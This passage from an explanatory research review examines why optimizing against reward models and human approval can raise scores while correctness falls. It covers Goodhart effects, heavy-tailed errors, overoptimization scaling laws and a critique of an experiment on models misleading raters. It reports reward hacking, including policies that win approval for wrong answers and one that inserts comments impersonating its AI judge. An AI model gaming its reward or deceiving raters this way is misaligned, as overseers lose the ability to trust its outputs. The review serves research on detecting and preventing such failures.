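Quality sometimes falls as the proxy rises, as it did in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues. *Decision System Engineering* makes the same objection about best-of-n sampling in reward-model experiments: selection under normal noise reproduces the shortfall in true reward but cannot produce the later decline. Defenders of the regressional reading therefore have to relax at least one assumption.

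Selecting on a noisy score can lower quality if the amount of noise depends on quality. Suppose raters score good answers consistently but give bad answers widely varying scores. The highest scores may then go mostly to lucky bad answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that, with normal noise of this kind and quality confined to a fixed range, best-of-n converges on the quality level where the noise is greatest. If that level is below average, selection with a large enough n does worse than picking at random. Heavy-tailed noise, which produces extreme errors more often than a normal distribution does, can also make quality fall.

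Repeated selection can also produce measured gains while quality falls. Hu and Tang consider a process in which every proposed change is equally harmful and each round uses fresh test questions. Some changes look like improvements by chance. The process adopts them, records a measured gain each time, and gets steadily worse. Ordinary best-of-n avoids this because it compares outputs from a fixed model instead of building on earlier mistakes.

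When rewards are biased, even pure reweighting can make correctness rise and then fall as optimization gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues construct an example for sycophancy that also applies to correctness. Suppose that half of all outputs are correct and earn a reward of 1, while incorrect outputs earn 0, except for 1% of them that earn 5. Correct outputs have the higher average reward, so weak optimization at β = 0.5 raises correctness from 50% to 60%. Correctness then falls to 52% at β = 1 and 3% at β = 2, because the few incorrect outputs with very high rewards dominate. Best-of-1,000 would also select one of them almost every time.

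These replies show that selection can lower quality without any learned strategy, but accepting them means dropping the prediction that quality never falls. The noisy-measure explanation then allows quality to rise, stay flat or fall, so the shape of the curve alone cannot refute it. A fair test would first measure errors on the starting policy's outputs, calculate the curve those errors imply, and then compare it with the result of training.

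### The ideal optimum and real training

The covariance theorem for training describes a policy at the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates this optimum because model capacity and computing power are limited. Their analysis of rater bias also assumes unlimited comparison data. The optimal policy reweights the answers to each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change the network's answers to others in ways the theorem does not describe.

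Reweighting also includes cases where the model has, for practical purposes, learned to produce an output it almost never produced before. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. At β = 1, an output that the starting policy would produce once in a billion draws could make up about half of the trained policy's outputs if its reward were 21 points higher than all the others. Under the formula, this is a shift in probability, but nobody would find that output by sampling the starting policy a few thousand times.

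Defenders can instead rely on the best-of-n theorem, which requires no approximation to training. They can then test whether selection is a sufficient explanation by comparing best-of-n with training at the same proxy reward, even if training follows the ideal formula imperfectly. Wen and colleagues did not collect human judgments of best-of-n outputs, so their results don't allow this comparison.

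## The case that training leaves the region where ratings are reliable

A reward model learns from judgments of one set of outputs, usually written by the starting policy or a similar model. As training proceeds, the policy's outputs become less like that set, and the reward model's scores may stop tracking quality. This is the extremal explanation of the gap between approval and correctness. For example, Gao and colleagues note that a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better may keep favoring length past the point where it helps.

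Unlike independent normal noise, this reading predicts a turning point, past which quality falls while the score keeps rising.

### Measuring the turning point

Tracking answer quality throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n sampling and once with PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

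Proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose and then fell. The labels came from a perfectly consistent judge, so they contained no random errors that could explain the decline. The proxies' errors came from imitating that judge imperfectly.

The averages are smooth, but scores on a single prompt can jump. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold reward (−0.34 against 0.48).

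### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward to 0. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold reward:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive coefficients estimated from the data, and their values differ by method. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.

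Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where gold reward is β times that distance. Gold reward returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance under best-of-n and at about 2.7 times under reinforcement learning.

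Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. Gold reward then peaks with a gain of 1 at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs. The gain falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4. Reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so few developers would get that far by selection. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls to zero at a divergence of about 55.

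Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from theory. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has stronger support. The researchers chose it using samples of up to 1,000 outputs, then extended the experiment to 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold reward well.

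A similar hump appears when there is no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on the comparisons. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fit these results too, although a quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fit about as well. Many of the runs that could move furthest from the starting policy performed best after a quarter of the data.

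Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second, with each winning once. If the starting policy is equally likely to give either of those two, DPO only requires that they stay equally likely. A policy can meet this requirement by splitting its probability evenly between them, or by giving nearly all of it to the third answer, which no one has judged.

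### What the coefficients might mean

Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients α and β to two kinds of Goodhart effect. Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d. If independent noise were the only problem, gold reward would be a constant fraction of proxy reward and would follow a less steep straight line. They therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional loss. The β term bends the line downward, and they attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had smaller β, which they take as a sign that larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar outputs. Under this interpretation, they calculate that fresh feedback would reduce the β loss but leave the regressional loss unchanged.

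This division is based on the shape of the curves. Noise that is larger for bad outputs than for good ones can also bend the curve, even if every output is of a familiar kind. Proxy reward was also not quite linear in d, and a straight-line fit failed. A more direct test would compare a reward model's accuracy on outputs from early and late in training.

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Its effect was much the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

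### Larger policies and different methods

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. If overoptimization were a learned strategy, the more capable policy should have been better at it, so this result counts somewhat against that explanation. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

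Later results on model size are mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak AI judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. A stronger panel of judges rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited during training, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three policies. Rafailov and colleagues found more overoptimization in their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, than in one with 6.9 billion.

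Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a contrary case. They trained story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against 4-billion-parameter AI judges. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, the largest policy reached the highest gold rating but began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. The researchers do not claim to know the cause. They located the peaks by training step, so the largest policy may have peaked earlier just because it moved further with each step.

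At the same proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave close but not identical results. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap at first but later reached a higher peak. Repeatedly sampling from an unchanged model was still enough to produce most of the pattern in this setup.

### When extreme errors are common

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution has a light tail.

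El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and study how score and quality correlate among the highest-scoring options. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation shrinks toward zero very slowly as selection becomes stricter, and average quality keeps rising. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, average quality rises and then levels off. They call optimization that no longer helps "weak" Goodhart.

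In "strong" Goodhart, further optimization does harm. This happens when quality is bounded and the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the expected excess over a cutoff grows in proportion to the cutoff. Suppose errors above x exceed it by x/2 on average, and only outputs that score above 10 are kept. An output with quality 1 needs an error of at least 9, so the average score of such outputs is 1 + 9 + 4.5 = 14.5. An output with quality 0 needs an error of at least 10, so the average is 10 + 5 = 15. Among the outputs that are kept, the worse ones therefore score higher on average.

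As the score cutoff rises, average quality first increases and then falls back to its level without selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors are thick-tailed. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.9, one should keep about the top half of the options. Even at 0.99, one should keep at least the top 14%. If quality has a much heavier tail than the error, however, the highest scores are an excellent guide to quality.

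If rating errors are independent of quality, the outputs that pass a cutoff can't be worse on average than the starting outputs, because a better output is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. If selection does lower average quality below its starting level, the errors must depend on quality. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the true benefit to the customer fell below zero, so heavy-tailed noise alone is a poor explanation for that result.

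The outcome can be much worse when quality and error are dependent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality, but the worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors, and average quality falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that dependence is fairly harmless when quality and error are jointly normal and quality varies more than error. In their heavy-tailed example, where large errors accompany low quality, selection drives quality to its minimum.

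### Why a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty does not guarantee protection against extreme errors when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can gain a huge proxy reward by very occasionally producing a wildly overrated output, with barely any change to its overall behavior.

Suppose the starting policy's outputs have errors above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that its outputs have errors above t with probability 10/t.

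| t | Starting rate | New rate | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

The reward gain is the same in both rows, but the KL divergence falls almost to zero as the overrated outputs become rarer and more extreme. Nearly all the policy's outputs are unchanged, so users would notice no improvement. This strategy isn't feasible when errors are normally distributed, because producing an output with an error of 1,000 standard deviations 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

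Kwa and colleagues proved only that such policies exist, and note that training may not find them. They also proved that loosening the penalty raises average quality without limit when quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting the Rényi divergence, rather than the KL divergence, keeps the reward gain bounded. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new and old probabilities. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio first and then takes the logarithm, so a few outputs that have become much more likely dominate it. It rises from 11.5 in the first row of the table to 18.4 in the second, while the KL penalty shrinks.

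### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores of the chat model's texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller reward model's scores of random strings. The larger reward model's scores of random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme rewards found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

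*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) adds support from a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters. On competition mathematics problems, the top 20% of the model's scores closely followed a normal curve, although the rest of the distribution was irregular. These findings suggest light tails but are not conclusive. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail model or check whether their estimates were stable at different cutoffs.

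Approval can't have a heavy tail, because a rater either approves an output or doesn't, so one output can never offset thousands of others. The pass-or-fail reward that Wen and colleagues used for programs can't have one either, so heavy tails can't explain why their raters approved more incorrect programs.

Light tails make the decline that Gao and colleagues measured hard to explain, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, in that outputs a reward model greatly overrates may have features that make them bad. They also consider it possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones, or that a better search would find extreme rewards in the public models too.

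Evidence from problems with checkable answers supports the idea that a rating's reliability depends on how high it is. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), reward models scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more. This wider spread can make incorrect responses more common than correct ones among the highest scores, even when both sets of scores are normally distributed. For example, suppose half of all responses are correct, with an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the incorrect ones have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Most of the responses that score above any cutoff higher than 3 are then incorrect.

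| Responses scoring above | Share that are correct |
|---|---|
| No cutoff | 50% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 7% |

*Whether or Where?* reports that when a reward model scored answers to mathematics problems together with the questions, the top-scoring 1% were correct 5.3 percentage points more often than the rest. When it scored the answers alone, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than the rest. These answers were also shorter, had fewer equations and were less likely to state a final answer clearly.

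### How much optimization the data can support

If scores are reliable only near the judged outputs, more judgments should allow more optimization. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. More data raised gold reward and reduced the decline, but they found no simple formula for the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, each possible output has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the largest KL divergence allowed. However a developer uses the comparisons, the average gain in gold reward is at most

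σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

or roughly σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}) when data are plentiful. The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments:

- A policy that moves a KL divergence of K can't raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about the others, so no policy can do better than choosing the best of those 2pM. The bound on the highest of n normal draws then gives the second limit.

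With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7. The gain therefore can't exceed 4.2σ, even if the KL divergence goes above 8.7. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.7σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend allowing a divergence of about log(pM), because a smaller one wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, which they trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

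The fit is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A straight line in log M also explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, because √(log M) and log M are almost linearly related over this range. Statistical tests favored √(log M) for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held in a version with noisy labels, where about a third of the 300,000 preferences were reversed.

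The theorem limits how high gold reward can go but does not require it to fall. To show that the limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each output at its expected gold reward given the data. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment. With it, proxy and gold reward agree on average however hard one optimizes, so a growing gap means the reward model is overconfident about outputs it has little information on. The experiments used only best-of-n and reweighting of a fixed set of samples, with no policy training or human preferences.

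### From reward models to raters

All of these scaling experiments compare proxy reward with a gold standard that is itself a model, so they don't measure raters' own mistakes. In the riddle example, the proxy's choice from 30,000 answers was about a pothole. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge", so it was an improvement by the experiment's standard.

Training may also leave the region where a gold model is reliable. Raychev and colleagues used a gold model that agreed with 79% of readers' preferences between human-written stories, but they did not have people judge the stories that the trained policies wrote. In one run with a high gold rating, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line.

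The extremal reading can still apply to raters, because people also rely on habits that work for familiar outputs. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, raters wrote simple tests that were reliable on the starting policy's programs but less reliable on the trained model's. The experiment measured approval only for those two models and at no point in between, so it can't show a turning point or test either of the fitted curves.

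Unfamiliarity alone should make raters reject more correct outputs as well as accept more incorrect ones, but most of the change Wen and colleagues found was in how often raters accepted incorrect outputs. Training against a flawed reward could explain this, since it favors outputs that score too high and discards those that score too low. But the errors would then depend on the direction in which training moved the policy, as well as how far. Wen and colleagues' comparison run supports a role for direction, since training on actual correctness also changed the policy but raised the false positive rate far less. The evidence would be stronger if the two policies had moved equally far from the starting policy.

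Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because they considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the fitted curves might no longer hold for models that could. Their largest policy, from 2022, had 6 billion parameters, so the smooth curves are little evidence about whether a much more capable model would target its raters.

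## The case that a faulty setup produced the gap

The explanations so far assume that the model had a fair chance to become more correct during training. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue that it did not have one in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Chandna's team had planned to extend that experiment using AI feedback, but noticed odd behavior when they reran the published code. They published their re-examination in the 2026 blog post track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they argue that this experiment reveals little about ordinary training on the judgments of paid raters.

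### What the training code left out

The trained models in the reruns chose answers oddly, with each picking the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting checkpoint released with the published code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then found that the policy rarely had enough information to answer. The code cut each story after 482 tokens, although the average story is about 5,000 tokens long. Some cutting was unavoidable because the starting policy, Llama 2, accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but that is 8.5 times the code's limit.

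They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o answered no in about 86–88% of cases. It chose the correct answer from the full story more than 90% of the time, so it could handle the questions, but that doesn't prove it could tell when a shortened story was enough.

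The reward models had even less information. During training they received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper never mentions this. An appendix table in that paper does leave the story out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A reader could therefore easily assume that both models had the text.

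The human raters in the final evaluation could consult the passage, and they still approved more wrong answers after training. That measurement is still valid despite the faults in the code, but the faults matter for explaining what caused the change and for judging how likely it is in other training runs.

### Why only persuasion could improve

If the shortened story leaves both options equally likely to be right, a policy that picks A with probability a is correct with probability a × ½ + (1 − a) × ½. This equals ½ for any a, so training cannot raise accuracy on such a question.

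If 14% of questions are answerable and the rest are coin flips, the maximum accuracy is 0.14 × 100% + 0.86 × 50%, or 57%. The original policy started at about 52%, so even perfect training would have added only about 5 points. The maximum may be higher, because the wording of a question can give hints. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people who saw only the question and the two options chose correctly 60% of the time on hard questions from the same dataset. If people did that well on the unanswerable questions, the maximum would be about 65%.

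Even if a policy can find the right answer, training makes correct answers more common only if they tend to score higher than incorrect ones, according to the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues. A reward model that cannot see the story can prefer the correct option only when that option looks more plausible. If the wrong option looks more plausible equally often, gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Better arguments raise the score for either option, and the reward model cannot check quotations against the story.

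Under these conditions, training can improve almost nothing except how convincing the arguments are. This would also explain why correctness barely moved in the original experiment.

The preference for one letter also makes learning harder. The theorem includes the factor q(1 − q), where q is the starting frequency of the behavior. This factor is about 0.10 for a policy that answers B with probability 0.885 on every question, compared with 0.25 for one that picks each letter half the time. Even with an accurate reward, correctness would at first rise only about 40% as fast for the policy that prefers B.

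### What happened in the reruns

Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering setup with the general reward model. With roughly the original settings, proxy reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching to Llama 3.1, a model that could read longer texts. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy write its reasoning before its answer, whereas the original prompt had asked for the answer first. In a third run, they kept the new model and prompts but again truncated the policy's stories and withheld them from the reward model.

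| Run | Story given to the policy | Story given to the reward model | Accuracy | Proxy up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | Cut short | None | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| New model and prompts | Full | Full | 49% → 72% | No |
| New model and prompts, story removed again | Cut short | None | Stayed near chance | No |

In the second run, proxy reward and accuracy rose together. The training curves show an even larger rise in accuracy, from 36% to 70%. But guessing between two options would give about 50%, so some early outputs probably contained no usable answer. If so, part of the rise came from learning the required format.

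The second and third runs differ only in access to the story, so comparing them gives good evidence that the missing text kept accuracy from rising. The missing text explains the original pattern less well, because the pattern did not return when Chandna and colleagues removed the text again. They attribute the pattern entirely to the missing text in their summary, but something else they changed, either the model or the prompts, must also matter.

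The new prompts may be one reason. They describe a system that marks each quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. If the marks were present in training, inventing evidence would have earned less reward even when the reward model couldn't see the story. The researchers did not run Llama 3.1 with the old prompts and shortened stories, which would have separated the effect of the model from that of the prompts. Each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the researchers could run only one at a time.

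They also count a run as showing the pattern only if proxy reward rises and accuracy falls. A run where proxy reward rises and accuracy stays at 50% would not count, although Wen and colleagues emphasized rising approval with flat correctness. In the original run, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, so a small chance difference could change whether a run counts.

No human raters judged any of the new outputs. Chandna and colleagues reason that a model must exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so a model that doesn't exploit the reward model shouldn't exploit people either. That is plausible, but the remaining wrong answers could be more convincing even when there are fewer of them. Suppose raters approve 70% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones at the start, and training raises correctness from 49% to 72%. If approval of incorrect outputs also climbs to 65%, overall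 approval rises from 55% to 69%, and the gap between approval and correctness falls from +6 points to −3. The gap would shrink while raters became much worse at catching errors. Only human judgments of the corrected model's wrong answers could rule this out.

The reruns also cover only one of the three original setups. Chandna and colleagues see no reason why the task-specific reward model would be free of the same problems, since it also lacked the story, but they did not test it.

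### The programming result

The faults in the programming setup were milder. The code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues added a marker to the end of every description and found that the limit cut it off in roughly a third of cases. The programs had the same limit, and some of the benchmark's sample solutions are longer than that.

These limits could have encouraged the features that made the trained model's programs hard to judge. A policy that loses reward when its program runs out of space may learn to write densely, and one that sees only part of a problem may add complicated code to cover cases the missing text might mention. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found fewer helper functions and more complex control flow after training. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

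The programming result survives the critique better than the question-answering results do. The starting policy solved about 35% of the problems, so it could already write correct programs. The reward required a program to pass the two simplest tests, so it could detect many errors, and every fully correct program earned it. However, the result rests on only ten raters, and the reward was not learned from human judgments.

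### The defense of the original design

Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the original paper, told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model had no access to the story because human judges in earlier work had no access to it either. That work, a study by Khan and colleagues, also supplied the human judgments used to train the task-specific reward model.

Those judges had help that the reward model did not. The models arguing to them had read the whole story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Over three rounds, either two models defended opposite answers or the judge could question a single adviser. People chose correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 78% with a single adviser, compared with 60% with no help. A judge can evidently do well without reading the text if there is another way to check the arguments against it.

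The same study also partly supports the defense. When Khan and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to make a single adviser more persuasive, an AI judge became less accurate, because advisers defending wrong answers gained more from the selection than those defending right ones. Verified quotations did not prevent this. However, the researchers ran each question once with the adviser assigned the right answer and once with the wrong one, so advisers were right exactly half the time, however persuasive they became.

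*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training can also raise approval. An AI judge sided with a lone adviser 36% of the time before training and 50% afterward. The researchers suspect the starting figure was low partly because the judge had learned from transcripts of different advisers. This adviser, too, argued for an assigned answer, so the rise in approval cannot show whether a model free to choose its answer would have gained approval through persuasion or by answering correctly.

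The original team has also answered the criticism more fully. They describe the trained model as a model organism, a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it, and say that flaws in the reward were part of the design. They did not prompt the model to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward it for deceiving. They note that common training software cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to accept this. They see withholding the story as a way to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

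The last argument is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes can at least look for a quotation in the passage, but the reward model could never check one, so it was less able to verify answers than the people it was meant to imitate. Calling the model a model organism also changes what the experiment can establish. The paper contrasts its own "standard, innocuous practices" with studies that used deliberately flawed rewards. If its own flaws were also deliberate, the question-answering results show what can happen when nothing in training can check an answer, but they indicate little about how often normal training has this effect.

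The critique does not address one piece of evidence in the team's favor. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, correctness rose on the story questions as well as on the programs. If the policy saw the same shortened stories in that run, it was at least partly able to find the right answers, and the blind reward would then explain more of the flat accuracy than the missing text does. But a model can also learn from true labels that correct options tend to be worded a certain way, which would raise its score even if it didn't read the story.

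### Checking the setup before training

A widening gap is evidence that training favored persuasion over correctness only if the policy could have produced correct answers and the reward could have distinguished them from incorrect ones. An experimenter can test both conditions with little effort before training begins.

An experimenter can check whether answers are reachable by reading the exact text the policy receives after any truncation. An end marker like the one Chandna and colleagues used shows how many prompts are incomplete. A person or a strong model can then try to answer from both the shortened and the full text, and a large difference in accuracy means the policy is missing information it needs. Counting how often each letter appears would have exposed the preference for B. Sampling many outputs and checking whether any is correct, a common test for programs, is useless for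 two-option questions because ten random guesses include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time. A short training run on true correctness is a more direct test, provided the experimenter measures the result on new questions.

To test whether the reward model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the experimenter can have one model write an argument for each option and count how often the reward model scores the correct side higher. Both arguments should concern the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison. A result near 50% means the reward model can't tell which side is correct. With 400 questions the standard error is 2.5 points, so a result of 60% would be clearly better than chance. Scoring the arguments again without the story shows whether the reward model uses it.

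A setup can pass these checks and still develop a gap later. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge as the reward. A comparison run that rewarded true answers reached 77% accuracy on problems outside the training set, so higher accuracy was possible. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the model could before training. When the judge provided the reward, accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth as training went on, so a reward that favors correct answers at the start may stop doing so.

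The judge's ability to check answers still mattered. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words, the policy learned to exploit it sooner. Their experiment shows that a gap between reward and correctness can open without the faults that Chandna and colleagues found, but it does not show that a gap between human approval and correctness can. The policy exploited the judge mainly by inserting comments that impersonated it. These comments appeared in nearly all the policy's outputs by 60% of the way through training, and a human rater would probably notice them.

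## Whether the errors are random or shared between raters

Even in a sound setup, a rater may approve a wrong answer through a slip that nobody else would repeat, or because the answer would fool most people who read it. The exploitation reading requires these shared mistakes, while slips alone are enough for the regressional reading. A developer can begin to tell the two kinds of mistake apart by having a new rater judge the same answers.

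### Asking a held-out rater

A held-out rater is a person whose judgments played no part in training. Suppose again that a model is right half the time, and that a rater approves 70% of its correct outputs and 40% of its incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the rater approves 350 correct ones and 200 incorrect ones, and a developer keeps only those 550. On the kept outputs, the rater's approval and false positive rates are both 100%, but correctness is only 350/550, or 63.6%. The gap between approval and correctness has grown from 5 points to 36.4, although the model has not changed.

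Suppose a held-out rater with the same error rates judges the 550 outputs. If the two raters' errors are independent, the second rater approves 70% of the 350 correct outputs and 40% of the 200 incorrect ones. That is 325 approvals, or 59.1%, slightly below the 63.6% of outputs that are correct, so the gap disappears. If the errors are fully shared, the second rater approves all 550, and the gap stays at 36.4 points.

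Most pairs of raters fall somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' verdicts on incorrect outputs. The probability that both approve an incorrect output is f² + ρf(1 − f), where the second term is the covariance of their verdicts. Dividing by f, the probability that the first rater approves it, gives the held-out rater's false positive rate on the kept outputs:

f + ρ(1 − f)

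The same steps give t + ρ(1 − t) for correct outputs. If ρ is the same for both kinds of output, the example works out as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Held-out false positive rate | Held-out approval | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 59.1% | −4.5 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 69.3% | +5.7 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 79.5% | +15.9 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | +36.4 |

At a correlation of 0.25, the gap between approval and correctness is almost the same as before selection, because both have risen. But the false positive rate has risen from 40% to 55%, so it is the more sensitive measure of shared error.

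If the gap between approval and correctness remains when new raters judge the outputs, it can't be due to noise specific to the original raters. But this doesn't show that the model targets raters' weaknesses, because in this example, selecting outputs by one person's approval also selected outputs that fool other people.

Researchers use the same test on AI judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as the sign of exploitation. According to the paper, a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so it can't make the gap grow.

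A bias that adds the same amount to every score leaves the gap between approval and correctness unchanged, but approve-or-reject verdicts with fixed error rates can change it. If correctness rises by 10 points, approval rises by 3 points for a rater who approves 70% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones, and by 8 points for a rater who approves 90% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones. The gap changes in both cases although neither rater has changed, so an experimenter should compare false positive rates as well as approval.

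### The new raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues

The reward models used by Wen and colleagues were based on judgments from Chatbot Arena and the study by Khan and colleagues, and different people judged the outputs. Those who rated the answers to questions came from the freelance site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Their false positive rates still rose by about 24 points, so noise specific to the training raters can't explain the result.

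The separation was less clear for programs, because the researchers had based the reward on how their subjects checked code in the pilot study.

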